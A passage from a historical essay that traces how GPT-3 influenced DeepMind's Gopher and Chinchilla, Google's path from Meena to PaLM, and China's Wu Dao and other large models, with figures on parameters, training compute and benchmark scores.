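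Rae and colleagues tested Gopher on 152 tasks, and it beat the best published language model result on 100 of the 124 tasks that had one. Gopher scored 60% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which GPT-3 had scored 43.9% and human experts would score about 90%. Forecasters competing for prizes had expected 57% by June 2022 and 63% by June 2023, so Gopher was ahead of their forecasts.

The result that gave *Fortune* its headline needs more caution because DeepMind presented the questions to Gopher in a different format from the one used for GPT-3. Gopher correctly answered 71.6% of reading-comprehension questions from high-school examinations, while GPT-3 answered 46.8% and paid human workers 69.4%. In a later paper, DeepMind's researchers warned that the two models' scores on this test are not comparable.

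### Where size did not help

Like OpenAI, DeepMind trained smaller versions of its model on the same text. The five smaller models had from 44 million to 7.1 billion parameters. Gopher improved on the best of these by more than a quarter on 79 of the 152 tasks and by a smaller margin on 57. It did the same or worse on the remaining 16.

The gains were largest in subjects that depend on knowledge, such as medicine, science and the humanities. They were much smaller in mathematics, logic and common sense, and Gopher did worse than smaller versions on abstract algebra and high-school mathematics. Results from a fact-checking test may partly explain why. Larger models were better at telling true claims from false ones, but not at telling false claims from claims that the available evidence couldn't settle. Rae and colleagues concluded that the larger models had learned more facts but did not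 understand misinformation more deeply. They thought scale alone was unlikely to bring breakthroughs in certain kinds of mathematical and logical reasoning.

These findings gave DeepMind reason to keep pursuing several approaches. On the same day as Gopher, it published Retro, which looks up relevant passages in a text database as it writes. According to DeepMind, a Retro model with 7 billion parameters matched GPT-3 at language modelling with less than a tenth of the training compute.

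DeepMind turned Gopher into a conversational system by giving it a prompt that described a respectful and polite assistant. It could discuss cell biology for several turns and supply a working link to Wikipedia. It also stated confidently that Naomi Osaka had won the 2021 US Open (Emma Raducanu had), and that no country in South America speaks French. The team then trained a version further on about 5 billion tokens of dialogue, but in 1,400 comparisons human raters liked it and the prompted version equally. DeepMind had a chatbot of sorts a year before ChatGPT but kept it for research, although OpenAI was already selling GPT-3 to customers.

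### Chinchilla

Gopher followed Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 advice to use most of any extra compute for a larger model. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) showed less than four months after Gopher's announcement that this advice was wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, many of whom had also worked on Gopher, trained more than 400 models to find which combination of size and data gave the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. The models had from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters and were trained on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens.

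They answered the question in three ways. In one, they trained models of each size for four different lengths of time and picked out, for every amount of compute, whichever model had the lowest loss at that point. In another, they fixed nine compute budgets and tried many model sizes within each. A model that was too small could not make good use of the data, and one that was too large saw too little of it, so the losses formed a valley whose lowest point marked the best size. The third way was to fit a formula to all the final losses:

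L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens, and *E* the loss that even a perfect model of the text would have. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third for training on too little text. Since compute is about 6 × *N* × *D*, a developer with a fixed compute budget can lower one penalty only by raising the other. The loss is lowest when shifting a little compute between parameters and tokens no longer helps, which happens when αA / N^α = βB / D^β. The best number of parameters therefore grows as compute to the power β / (α + β), and the best number of tokens as compute to the power α / (α + β). If α and β are about equal, both powers are about one half.

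| Estimate | Power for parameters | Power for tokens | Best use of 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 29 times the parameters, 3.5 times the tokens |
| DeepMind, lowest loss along training runs | 0.50 | 0.50 | 10 times the parameters, 10 times the tokens |
| DeepMind, fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 | 9.5 times the parameters, 10.5 times the tokens |
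| DeepMind, fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 | 8 times the parameters, 12 times the tokens |

At the budgets of the time, the new rule meant training on roughly 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two per parameter, and Gopher on about one. Under the rule, a model with 175 billion parameters should be trained on about 4 trillion tokens, which would take more than ten times the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3. DeepMind's estimates suggest that the best use of GPT-3's compute would have been to train a model of around 50 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens.

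Hoffmann and colleagues tested the rule by building Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its training used as much compute as Gopher's, 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, but it was a quarter of the size and was trained on more than four times as much text. The table gives scores in per cent.

| Test | GPT-3 (175 billion) | Gopher (280 billion) | Chinchilla (70 billion) |
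|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, academic and professional knowledge | 43.9 | 60.0 | 67.6 |
| LAMBADA, last word of a passage, no examples | 76.2 | 74.5 | 77.4 |
| TriviaQA, trivia questions, 64 examples | 71.2 | 61.3 | 72.3 |
| Natural Questions, 64 examples | 29.9 | 28.2 | 35.5 |
| Winogrande, common sense, no examples | 70.2 | 70.1 | 74.9 |

Gopher was no better than GPT-3 on four of these five tests, despite having more parameters and nearly twice the compute. Chinchilla beat both models on all five. It also did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU and on 58 of 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a varied collection of tests. It was still weaker than Gopher at formal logic and college mathematics. Chinchilla was also cheaper to run, because generating each token took about a quarter of the arithmetic that Gopher needed.

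The comparison was not perfectly controlled. DeepMind had also changed the training algorithm and the mixture of texts, and a model trained on four times as much text is more likely to have test questions in its training data. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged this risk of leaks and put more weight on tests where they seemed less likely. They had only two comparable models at the largest scale and none at intermediate scales. However, when they compared the model sizes that each law recommended for a smaller budget of 10²¹ FLOP, theirs did clearly better. They also found the same balance when they repeated part of the experiment on computer code.

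### How OpenAI's law went wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers start with large steps and gradually reduce them, and a model reaches its lowest loss only once the steps are small. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule, designed for a long run, for all their models, and estimated the results of shorter training from the loss partway through. The steps were still large at those points, so the estimated losses were higher than a run planned to be short would have reached. The distortion was greatest at small compute budgets, where it made the best model look too small, so the best size seemed to grow more steeply with the budget than it does.

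The experiments of 2020 had also used small models, many with fewer than 100 million parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left out the parameters that encode the vocabulary, which make up a large share of a small model but a tiny share of a large one. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) tested whether that choice could account for the gap. It used DeepMind's formula to simulate 20 models in the range of sizes OpenAI had used, and counted their parameters in OpenAI's way. The simulated models gave a power close to 0.73, although the formula implies about one half. If that is right, the learning rate may have mattered less than DeepMind thought, and most of the error came from fitting a straight line to the part of a curve that covers small models.

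DeepMind's numbers were less exact than they appeared. Hoffmann and colleagues' third method, a fitted formula, gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that governs parameters, which doesn't overlap with the 0.488 to 0.502 from their first method. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), which tried to replicate the fit from partly reconstructed data, disputed these confidence intervals. The dispute concerns the third method and its precision and doesn't affect the comparison between Chinchilla and Gopher.

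The rule also leaves out an expense that developers usually have to consider. As *Agentic Large Language Models* points out, 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but this doesn't include the cost of running the model afterwards. A company with many customers may do better to train a small model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, and developers have since done so deliberately.

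### How much of this GPT-3 explains

DeepMind changed its plans after May 2020, at least for the resources it gave to language models. The size of the change is hard to judge because neither Irving nor Hao says how large a model the team had intended to train before then. "Scaleup" could describe a modest project or one that occupied 4,096 chips for more than a month.

Gopher's training set-up is better evidence of OpenAI's influence. Gopher was trained on 300 billion tokens, as were GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, a model with 178 billion parameters from the Israeli company AI21 Labs. A much larger model from Microsoft and Nvidia used 270 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the similar figures to GPT-3's set-up and to the advice of Kaplan and colleagues. DeepMind is unlikely to have arrived at the same figure by working out the balance between model size and training data for itself, especially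 since the figure was far too low. It copied this mistake along with the rest of OpenAI's set-up. This shows that OpenAI influenced how DeepMind built Gopher, but not that it prompted DeepMind to build it, since a team that had already decided to build a large language model could have copied the set-up too.

Irving's testimony deserves a good deal of weight. He helped design Gopher, and as a DeepMind employee who had come from OpenAI he had reason to flatter either company, yet he gave both some of the credit. But someone else approved the spending. Hassabis, whom the Gopher paper lists as an adviser, or Koray Kavukcuoglu, who led research, could say more about why DeepMind gave the project so many chips. Hassabis's remarks to Mallaby about grounding explain why he was reluctant, but not what overcame his reluctance.

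Irving also did not specify whether the push from "GPT-3" came from the paper, the publicity that followed or what insiders already knew. Cottier estimates that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in the month Irving left, so he may have brought some knowledge of it with him. Anything DeepMind learned from him or his memo is not part of the demonstration effect.

The alignment project was enough to start the work, and DeepMind already had the chips. But it is doubtful that the project alone would have produced a model with 280 billion parameters by the end of 2020, because Hassabis distrusted the approach and his researchers saw scale as one option among several. Without GPT-3, DeepMind would most likely still have trained a large language model, but later or at a smaller size. Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 brought the work forward by about six months, with a wide margin of error.

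GPT-3 had much less influence on Chinchilla. DeepMind took the question from OpenAI, along with the practice of fitting power laws to small models and the rule of thumb for counting compute. But its answer came from its own 400 training runs and contradicted what OpenAI had published. DeepMind published that answer, which showed every competitor, including OpenAI, how to train a better model with the same amount of compute.

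## Google: from Meena to PaLM

Google's researchers needed less persuading of the value of scale than DeepMind's leaders did. They had invented the transformer and were already building larger models when OpenAI published GPT-3. This makes Google the hardest case for the claim that OpenAI's example prompted its rivals to build large language models.

Jeff Dean, who co-founded Google Brain in 2011 and later ran Google Research, wrote his undergraduate thesis in 1990 on training neural networks across many processors at once. He told the podcast Latent Space in February 2026 that when he returned to the subject at Google, he felt the company should make the networks much larger. His team had no sophisticated analysis of scaling, but he says it followed the saying "bigger model, more data, better results" for six or seven years. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, was talking about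 trillion-parameter models in 2017.

### What Google had built by June 2020

When GPT-3 appeared, Google's largest dense language model was T5, which dated from 2019 and had 11 billion parameters. Developers were meant to fine-tune it for each new task.

Meena was closer to GPT-3 in approach. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) introduced it in January 2020, the month Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws. Many earlier chatbots relied on rules, stored replies and separate modules for managing a conversation. The Google team asked whether it could instead simply make a single neural network bigger. Meena was a dense model with 2.6 billion parameters, trained to predict the next token in 40 billion words of public social media conversations.

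To find out how human Meena seemed, Adiwardana and colleagues had people judge whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. They added the second question to catch evasive answers. A program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" made sense 70% of the time but was never specific, so its score, the average of the two, was 35%. Meena scored 72%, or 79% with a filter and a better way of choosing words, and people scored 86%.

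The team also compared versions of Meena that differed in how well they predicted text. It measured this by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so Meena's best perplexity of 10.2 corresponds to a loss of about 2.3. Versions with lower perplexity seemed more human in conversation, and a straight line accounted for 93% of the variation between versions. Adiwardana and colleagues concluded that human-level conversation might be within reach if they could lower the perplexity further. Kaplan and colleagues had left open whether lower loss would make models more useful, and Google's results, published the same month, suggested that it would for chatbots.

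Meena was small but took a lot of compute to train. Cottier estimates 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about a third of what GPT-3 took, although GPT-3 had 67 times as many parameters. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, that is enough for Meena to have gone through its training conversations more than a hundred times. Google had therefore used compute on something like GPT-3's scale before OpenAI made GPT-3 public. Kaplan and colleagues would have advised using that much compute to train a far larger model.

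Google's largest models were sparse. On 30 June 2020, about a month after the GPT-3 paper, *GShard* (Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) described a translation model with 600 billion parameters. In every other layer of a transformer, a large set of alternatives, called experts, replaced one component. A small gating network scores the experts for each token, sends the token to at most two and combines their outputs. Adding experts therefore adds parameters but hardly any arithmetic per token.

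The gating network tends to send most tokens to a few experts, so the rest learn little. To counter this, Lepikhin and colleagues capped the number of tokens each expert could take, let the excess tokens skip the layer, and added a penalty for uneven use to the training loss.

Enlarging the model sixteenfold, from 37.5 billion parameters to 600 billion, increased the processor time needed for training only 3.6 times. The full model trained in four days on 2,048 processor cores and translated better from 100 languages into English than a dense model with 2.3 billion parameters, which had trained for six weeks on the same number of cores.

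GShard cannot have been a response to the GPT-3 paper, because just training its dense comparison model took longer than the time between the two publications. Lepikhin and colleagues also called scale a "sure-fire approach" to better models and cited earlier work on power laws, including Baidu's.

### What came afterwards

After GPT-3, Google continued to develop both sparse and dense models. In January 2021 it published Switch Transformer, a sparse model that had 1.6 trillion parameters according to *Pathways*, an Alignment Forum post by le nguyen hoang 1 (2021). LaMDA, a dense conversational model that followed Meena, had 137 billion parameters (AIwire, 2022). GLaM was another sparse model.

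| Model | Made public | Parameters | Design | Under way before the GPT-3 paper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 2019 | 11 billion | Dense | Yes, already published |
| Meena | January 2020 | 2.6 billion | Dense | Yes, already published |
| GShard | June 2020 | 600 billion | Sparse | Yes |
| Switch Transformer | January 2021 | 1.6 trillion | Sparse | The line of research was |
| LaMDA | May 2021 | 137 billion | Dense | The chatbot work was, at a much smaller size |
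| GLaM | December 2021 | 1.2 trillion | Sparse | The line of research was |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 540 billion | Dense | No sign of it |

The sparse models look like part of a programme Google would have continued anyway, but LaMDA and PaLM are harder to explain that way. Google's conversational models grew more than fiftyfold in the sixteen months to LaMDA, and eleven months later the company had PaLM, a dense model four times the size of LaMDA.

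The growth in dense models is more surprising because Dean had publicly argued against them. In *Introducing Pathways*, a Google blog post of October 2021, he described a plan for a single model that could do thousands or millions of tasks and handle text, images and sound together. One of its headings was "Today's models are dense and inefficient." He wrote that GShard and Switch Transformer used less than a tenth of the energy expected of dense models their size and were just as accurate. Six months later Google announced PaLM, a dense model and the first large model trained with the Pathways software.

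### A market in chips

Google had the transformer, the chips and people who believed in scale, but it did not build GPT-3 first. David Luan led engineering at OpenAI for more than two years, then led Google's work on language models for about a year before he started the AI company Adept in January 2022. He gave his explanation for Google's failure in a 2024 interview with Latent Space, *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*.

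Google Brain divided its computing power through what Luan calls the "Brain Credit Marketplace". Researchers received credits and used them to buy chips at prices set by supply and demand. This worked well enough for small experiments, and it suited a laboratory where, in Luan's description, people wrote papers with their three best friends. But anyone who wanted to train a giant model had to persuade "19 or 20" colleagues to stop their own work, which made a single very large project nearly impossible for individual researchers to start. Luan thought a research leader should move resources towards whatever was working and wind down the rest, and he said Google did not know how to do this.

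OpenAI had no such market, and its leaders could assign most of the company's chips to one project. Even so, while OpenAI was scaling up GPT-3, Luan woke up stressed every day because he assumed that Shazeer was doing the same work at Google with more chips and would finish first. If Google had given Shazeer half of its TPUs, Luan said, "they would have destroyed us."

Luan has an obvious interest in this story, in which his former team beats a larger rival by being bolder. He was also promoting a start-up built around a single goal. But when Latent Space asked Dean about Luan's explanation, he said he would "somewhat agree", even though he ran the division where the market operated and had good reason to defend it.

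Patel and Nishball (2023) report in *Google Gemini Eats The World*, a newsletter article on AI hardware, that after Meena, Shazeer wrote an internal memo titled "MEENA Eats The World". In it he predicted that language models would work their way into people's lives and take up most of the world's computing power. Patel and Nishball, who don't name their sources, say that decision-makers mostly ignored the memo or even laughed at it. If they are right, the people who could have assigned the chips did not share the belief in scale that Lepikhin and colleagues took for granted.

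The credit market continued at Google Brain after GPT-3. Luan's description of it comes from his year at Google, after he had left OpenAI, so at least some Brain researchers were still bargaining for chips when everyone in the field knew that OpenAI had used its own to train GPT-3.

### Dean's proposal to pool the chips

Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* that Google's researchers were shocked to see OpenAI get ahead of them with Google's own invention. In an internal presentation, Dean urged his division to combine the compute of its separate language and multimodal projects to train one giant model. A multimodal model handles images or sound as well as text. Hao writes that Google's leaders would not adopt the idea until ChatGPT alarmed them into declaring a "code red", and that Dean grumbled that the company had missed its chance to act sooner.

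Dean's own recollections broadly support this account but may concern a later attempt. He told Latent Space that he had argued in a one-page memo that "we were being stupid by fragmenting our resources". Google Research had people working on language models and others on multimodal ones, while DeepMind had Chinchilla and Flamingo, a model that works with images and text. DeepMind published both in spring 2022, so a memo that mentioned them could hardly date from the months after GPT-3. Most likely, Dean made his case at least twice, first within his own division and later for a joint effort with DeepMind.

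At a Google event transcribed in The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next* (2026), Dean described the memo as half a page long, shorter than in the earlier account. He complained that the company had been splitting its ideas and its chips between teams that barely worked together. Oriol Vinyals, who had worked on Gopher, recalled that the joint project, Gemini, began in early 2023. This agrees with Hao's account that the full pooling came only after ChatGPT.

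Google merged Brain with DeepMind in the same year and made Dean chief scientist. He told Fortune (2024) that the merger let the company "pool the compute" for one large effort. In 2026 Pichai and Hassabis announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Koray Kavukcuoglu would take over the merged laboratory, Hassabis would become its chair, and Dean was leaving Google to start a company.

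Google announced PaLM in April 2022, almost eight months before ChatGPT. It was the largest training job the company had ever run on its TPUs, so the refusal that Hao reports must have been narrower than a refusal to pay for scale. Google's leaders let one division train an enormous text model while DeepMind trained its own, but they turned down the more disruptive step of making everyone work on the same one.

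### PaLM

Narang and Chowdhery (2022) described PaLM on Google's research blog in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*. The model is a dense, decoder-only transformer with 540 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3. A decoder-only model, like GPT-3, uses a single network to read text from left to right and continue it. T5 and Meena also had an encoder, a separate part that first read the whole input.

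Google trained PaLM on 6,144 TPU chips, compared with 4,096 of an older type for Gopher. The chips were split between two pods, large groups of TPUs with fast connections between them. Each pod held the whole model and processed its own share of the text, and the two pods combined their updates to the model before the next step. Most of Google's earlier large language models, including LaMDA and GLaM, had been trained on a single pod. The chips did useful arithmetic at 57.8% of their theoretical maximum rate, which Narang and Chowdhery called the highest yet for a language model of this size. They reached this rate partly because a change to the network let them calculate two parts of each layer at the same time.

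PaLM was trained on 780 billion tokens of web pages, books, Wikipedia, conversations and computer code. At six operations per parameter per token, training took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, eight times the compute of GPT-3. PaLM had only 1.4 training tokens per parameter, slightly fewer than GPT-3. Hoffmann and colleagues had published their Chinchilla results less than a week before Google announced PaLM, too late to affect it. By their rule of 20 tokens per parameter, Google could have made better use of the same compute by training a model of about 145 billion parameters on 2.9 trillion tokens. Google's largest dense model thus had too few training tokens for its size, much like OpenAI's and DeepMind's.

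Narang and Chowdhery compared PaLM with earlier large models on 29 English-language tasks, giving each model a few examples in the prompt. PaLM beat the best earlier few-shot result on 28 of them. The earlier models included GPT-3, Gopher, Chinchilla and a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia.

PaLM's result in mathematics shows most clearly how far few-shot learning had come since GPT-3. GSM8K is a set of school problems that take several steps of arithmetic. PaLM solved 58% of them after seeing eight worked examples in its prompt. The previous best score was 55%, set by a version of GPT-3 that its developers had fine-tuned on 7,500 such problems and given a calculator and a second program to check its answers. Children aged 9 to 12, for whom the problems are intended, solve about 60%.

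Besides the model's size, the prompt also helped. Its eight examples spelled out the intermediate steps of each solution, which encourages the model to write out its own steps before answering. This method is called chain-of-thought prompting. Google had also made every digit a separate token, and Narang and Chowdhery suspected that this helped with arithmetic. Gopher, which used neither technique, had gained much less from scale in mathematics.

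Other results suggested that larger models needed less specialised training. Only 5% of PaLM's training text was computer code, yet it wrote programs about as well as a 12-billion-parameter OpenAI model trained on 50 times as much Python code. After further training on Python, PaLM repaired 82.1% of the faulty programs in one test so that they would compile, compared with 71.7% for the previous best system. PaLM could also explain why a newly written joke was funny.

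On 58 tasks from BIG-bench, PaLM's average score rose by a roughly constant amount each time the model grew by the same factor. Narang and Chowdhery took this as a sign that the gains from scale had not levelled off. Google had also trained smaller versions with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters. Its technical paper on PaLM reports, however, that on a significant number of BIG-bench tasks performance rose steeply only at the largest size. GPT-3's performance on three-digit addition had followed the same pattern.

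In the second sentence of their PaLM announcement, Narang and Chowdhery wrote that OpenAI's GPT-3 "first showed that large language models (LLMs) can be used for few-shot ...". They did not say that this had led Google to build such a model. Still, Google tested PaLM mainly the way OpenAI had tested GPT-3, with examples in the prompt, whereas it had built T5 for fine-tuning.

### Belief, design and chips

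GPT-3 can't have done much to convince Google's researchers that larger models are better. Adiwardana's and Lepikhin's teams had already published that finding from their own experiments, and Narang had co-written Baidu's 2017 paper on power laws before he moved to Google. Their managers may have been harder to convince. If Patel and Nishball are right about Shazeer's memo, the managers had dismissed the argument when one of the transformer's inventors made it, and a competitor's working model was probably more persuasive than another memo would have been.

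GPT-3's influence is clearest in the design of Google's models. Before May 2020 Google's largest models were sparse, and its dense ones were modest in size. PaLM, like GPT-3, was dense, decoder-only and trained on few tokens for its size, and Google built it that way shortly after Dean had publicly criticised dense models. A more mundane explanation is that the Pathways software was new and Google wanted to try it on a familiar kind of network. Narang and Chowdhery call the dense design "well-studied" and "well-established". But OpenAI had done much to establish it, and others had then repeated it, so even on this explanation Google was following GPT-3's example. Google did not keep to dense models, and Dean said in 2026 that the current Gemini models are built on the sparse, multimodal plan he had set out for Pathways.

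Some of OpenAI's influence reached Google through former OpenAI employees. Google thanked Luan and Rewon Child in its announcement of PaLM, and Child had co-written both OpenAI's January 2020 scaling-law paper and the GPT-3 paper. Anything Google learned from them in person is not part of the demonstration effect.

The allocation of chips changed most, and it matters most for judging whether GPT-3 made Google move sooner. In early 2020 a researcher had to bargain with colleagues for a large run, and by early 2022 one language model had 6,144 chips. GPT-3 is a plausible cause, but so are Google's new generation of TPUs and its software for spreading one model over two pods. Either would have made a run of PaLM's size more attractive even if OpenAI had published nothing. Cottier thinks OpenAI reached GPT-3's scale first chiefly because it was willing to use the compute. On that view, Google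 was held back more by not deciding to do the same than by lacking a technique. Hao's report of shocked researchers and Dean's presentation show that GPT-3 started an argument inside Google about how to use its computing power. Dean lost the part of the argument about building a single shared model, and won it only after ChatGPT. Without GPT-3, Google would very probably still have built some form of LaMDA, since Meena was already a step in that direction, but it would probably have built a dense model of PaLM's size later or built another sparse model instead.

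## China: Wu Dao and the company models

When OpenAI published GPT-3, Chinese laboratories had built nothing close to its size, so a change of plans is easier to see in China than at Google. In December 2020 researchers at Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) released CPM, a model with 2.6 billion parameters, about 1.5% as many as GPT-3. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *CPM*, described it as the largest Chinese language model they knew of. Less than five months later Huawei announced a dense model with 207 billion parameters, and by the end of 2021 two other Chinese companies had published even larger dense models.

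GPT-3 is the obvious explanation for such a sudden jump, and all four teams cited it in the abstracts of their papers. But the Chinese state had begun to fund ambitious AI research before GPT-3, and some of the companies had hardware to promote.

### How Wu Dao began

CPM was the first language model of Wu Dao, a BAAI project that was led by the Tsinghua computer scientist Tang Jie and grew to more than 100 researchers from several universities. *Wudao 2.0 (Jan/2022)* (Thompson, 2022) transcribes an interview in which Tang told the podcaster Craig Smith that he had the idea in 2018 and that the project officially started at the end of September or the beginning of October "last year". Smith released the interview in January 2022, but Tang referred to 2018 as three years earlier, so he was probably speaking in 2021 and meant the autumn of 2020.

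The project officially started about four months after the GPT-3 paper and two months after the excitement on Twitter. A team reacting to GPT-3 might well have needed that long to organise itself, but BAAI could also have been planning the project for other reasons.

If Tang remembers correctly, he wanted to train a model on all the data in the world before GPT-3 came out. Google's BERT, released in 2018, could have inspired that idea as easily as anything from OpenAI. But the idea led to no official project for two years, and GPT-3 could have helped turn it into one in 2020.

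When Smith asked about the project's motivation, Tang said the team wanted to build the largest pre-trained model. He brought up OpenAI later, when he divided the work into three stages. "Stage one we follow GPT-3 and follow DALL-E," he said. The team would then build something comparable with OpenAI's models, and it hoped eventually to build the best. Tang was describing the models his team imitated. DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, cannot have prompted the project, because it appeared in January 2021, about three months after Wu Dao's official start. Tang's remark is good evidence that OpenAI influenced what Wu Dao built, but weaker evidence that Wu Dao would not have existed without OpenAI.

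Tang also said that his group already had code for a mixture of experts when Google published one "last year", and had lost the chance to publish first. If he meant GShard, which came out in June 2020, his group had been preparing for very large models before Wu Dao officially began, and perhaps before GPT-3. But he may have meant Switch Transformer, from January 2021, in which case his remark is weak evidence about the group's work before GPT-3.

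BAAI was founded in November 2018, before GPT-3, and is sponsored by the Ministry of Science and Technology and Beijing's city government and Party committee. Ding and Xiao (2023) surveyed 26 Chinese models and interviewed researchers at leading laboratories for *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*. They judged BAAI to be China's most ambitious initiative explicitly aimed at artificial general intelligence. According to *Large Language Models for Chinese*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, BAAI's task was to help the government make China the global centre of AI. BAAI would therefore probably have tried large language models at some point even if OpenAI had published nothing. GPT-3 more likely affected when BAAI started on them and what it tried first.

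### The four models of Wu Dao 1.0

BAAI presented Wu Dao 1.0 in March 2021. The AI news site Synced described it as an effort to develop China's own large models after GPT-3. It consisted of four models. Wen Yuan was CPM under another name. Wen Lan, with a billion parameters, matched images with text, and Wen Su predicted the structure of biological molecules. Wen Hui, the largest, could write poetry and had 11.3 billion parameters, about a fifteenth as many as GPT-3.

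Zhang and colleagues complained that OpenAI had trained GPT-3 mostly on English and that Chinese researchers could not adapt it because OpenAI had not released the parameters. They trained CPM on 100 gigabytes of Chinese text, using 64 Nvidia V100 chips for two weeks. Ding and Xiao estimate that this took about 0.2% of GPT-3's training compute. Zhang and colleagues also used the GPT-3 paper as a practical guide, for example explaining their choice of batch size by comparison with OpenAI's 2.7-billion-parameter version.

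Like OpenAI, Zhang and colleagues trained smaller versions of their model to measure the effect of size. In one test, the model had to choose which of ten Chinese idioms belonged in a passage, without any training on the task. The version with 109 million parameters was right 43% of the time, the one with 334 million 52%, and the full model 69%. On two other tests, the middle version was no better than the smallest, and only the full model improved. They concluded that the benefits of size appear once a model passes some threshold. BAAI now had evidence from its own staff's work on a Chinese model that a larger one was worth building. According to a report cited by DeepLearning.AI, BAAI planned to enlarge Wen Yuan to 100 billion parameters within the year.

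Wen Hui was less closely modelled on OpenAI's work. It used a training objective called GLM (General Language Model), which combines the methods behind BERT and GPT-3. BERT learns by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides of a gap, which helps with tasks such as classifying a passage. GPT-3 uses only the preceding text, which suits it to writing. With GLM, whole stretches of text are hidden and the model learns to restore each one a token at a time. Given "She boiled the ___ and poured the tea", it can use the mention of tea to predict "water" or "kettle", whereas GPT-3 would have to predict the word from "She boiled the" alone. If the gap comes at the end of a passage, the task is almost the same as GPT-3's.

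Tang told Smith that GLM did better than the older methods at both understanding and writing. Whether or not he was right, his group was trying to improve on OpenAI's method within months of starting.

### What 1.75 trillion parameters meant

In June 2021 BAAI announced Wu Dao 2.0, with 1.75 trillion parameters, exactly ten times GPT-3's 175 billion. The ratio seems unlikely to be a coincidence. Tsinghua University's *A big new player in large-scale natural-language AI* reports that the developers pointed it out, and English-language newspapers and magazines presented the model as a sign that China was pulling ahead.

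The comparison was misleading because Wu Dao 2.0, unlike GPT-3, was sparse and used only some of its parameters on each token. *Yuan 1.0* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) states that each expert in the sparse models of the time, including Wu Dao, had at most about 10 billion parameters. A token passing through two such experts would use around 20 billion parameters, roughly a ninth as many as in GPT-3.

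M6-10T, a later model from the online retailer Alibaba, had 10 trillion parameters, 57 times as many as GPT-3, but took far less compute to train. According to Ding and Xiao's figures, Alibaba trained it on 512 chips in ten days, using about a fifty-seventh of GPT-3's compute. Such estimates are rough, but even if all the chips had run at their theoretical maximum speed throughout, the total would have been less than a fifth of GPT-3's.

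Ding and Xiao called Wu Dao 2.0 "overhyped" for other reasons too. Like its predecessor, it was a family of models, although press reports described a single system that could do everything from writing to protein folding. The family included a new version of CPM with 11 billion parameters, a sparse version with 198 billion, and CogView, which generated images from captions. It also included M6, which Alibaba had developed with Tsinghua. No published paper clearly described the model with 1.75 trillion parameters, so outsiders could not judge what it could do.

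The team had also not tested its system directly against GPT-3. "We didn't do that because we cannot get the API," Tang said. BAAI had nevertheless claimed in March that Wen Yuan performed comparably to GPT-3 on 20 Chinese tasks, and in June its developers claimed records on nine international benchmarks. They could take GPT-3's scores from OpenAI's publications but could not give it the same prompts as their own models. Ding and Xiao warned that differences in prompting may have made some results incomparable.

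Tang's team trained its largest models on a Sunway supercomputer with Chinese processors, and its models of 10 billion and 100 billion parameters on ordinary hardware. He said that in June 2021 the team had also started training a model with 100 trillion parameters, but stopped long before the loss settled because the purpose was to prove that it could be done. BaGuaLu, an April 2022 paper on the same line of work, reported training a sparse model with 14.5 trillion parameters and said the system could handle up to 174 trillion. These figures show the capacity of the machine and its software, but they are poor evidence that BAAI had spent as much on a finished language model as OpenAI spent on GPT-3.

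BAAI wanted Wu Dao 2.0 to have more parameters than GPT-3, and it drew on Google's work on mixtures of experts, which made it possible to add parameters with little extra computation. Wu Dao 2.0's design is therefore closer to Google's GShard and Switch Transformer, even though its parameter count makes GPT-3 the obvious comparison.

### The company models

Huawei, Inspur and Baidu chose dense models, while Alibaba built both kinds. The last column of the table compares each model's training compute with GPT-3's, using the estimates that Ding and Xiao collected.

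| Model | Developer | Made public | Parameters | Design | Training compute, relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPM | Tsinghua, BAAI | December 2020 | 2.6 billion | Dense | 0.2% |
| PLUG | Alibaba | April 2021 | 27 billion | Dense | 11% |
| PanGu-α | Huawei and partners | April 2021 | 207 billion | Dense | 19% |
| M6-10T | Alibaba | October 2021 | 10 trillion | Sparse | 2% |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | October 2021 | 245 billion | Dense | About the same |
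| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu, Peng Cheng Lab | December 2021 | 260 billion | Dense | 13% or about the same |

Huawei's engineers gave nearly the same reasons as the CPM team. In *PanGu-α*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021) wrote that OpenAI allowed only limited access to GPT-3 and had trained it mainly on English, and that they wanted to promote public research on Chinese models. They chose a similar design, "inspired by GPT-3 and our preliminary experiments". Huawei also used the model to promote its own products. It trained PanGu-α on 2,048 of its Ascend processors with its own software, and advertised that every layer of the system was Chinese.

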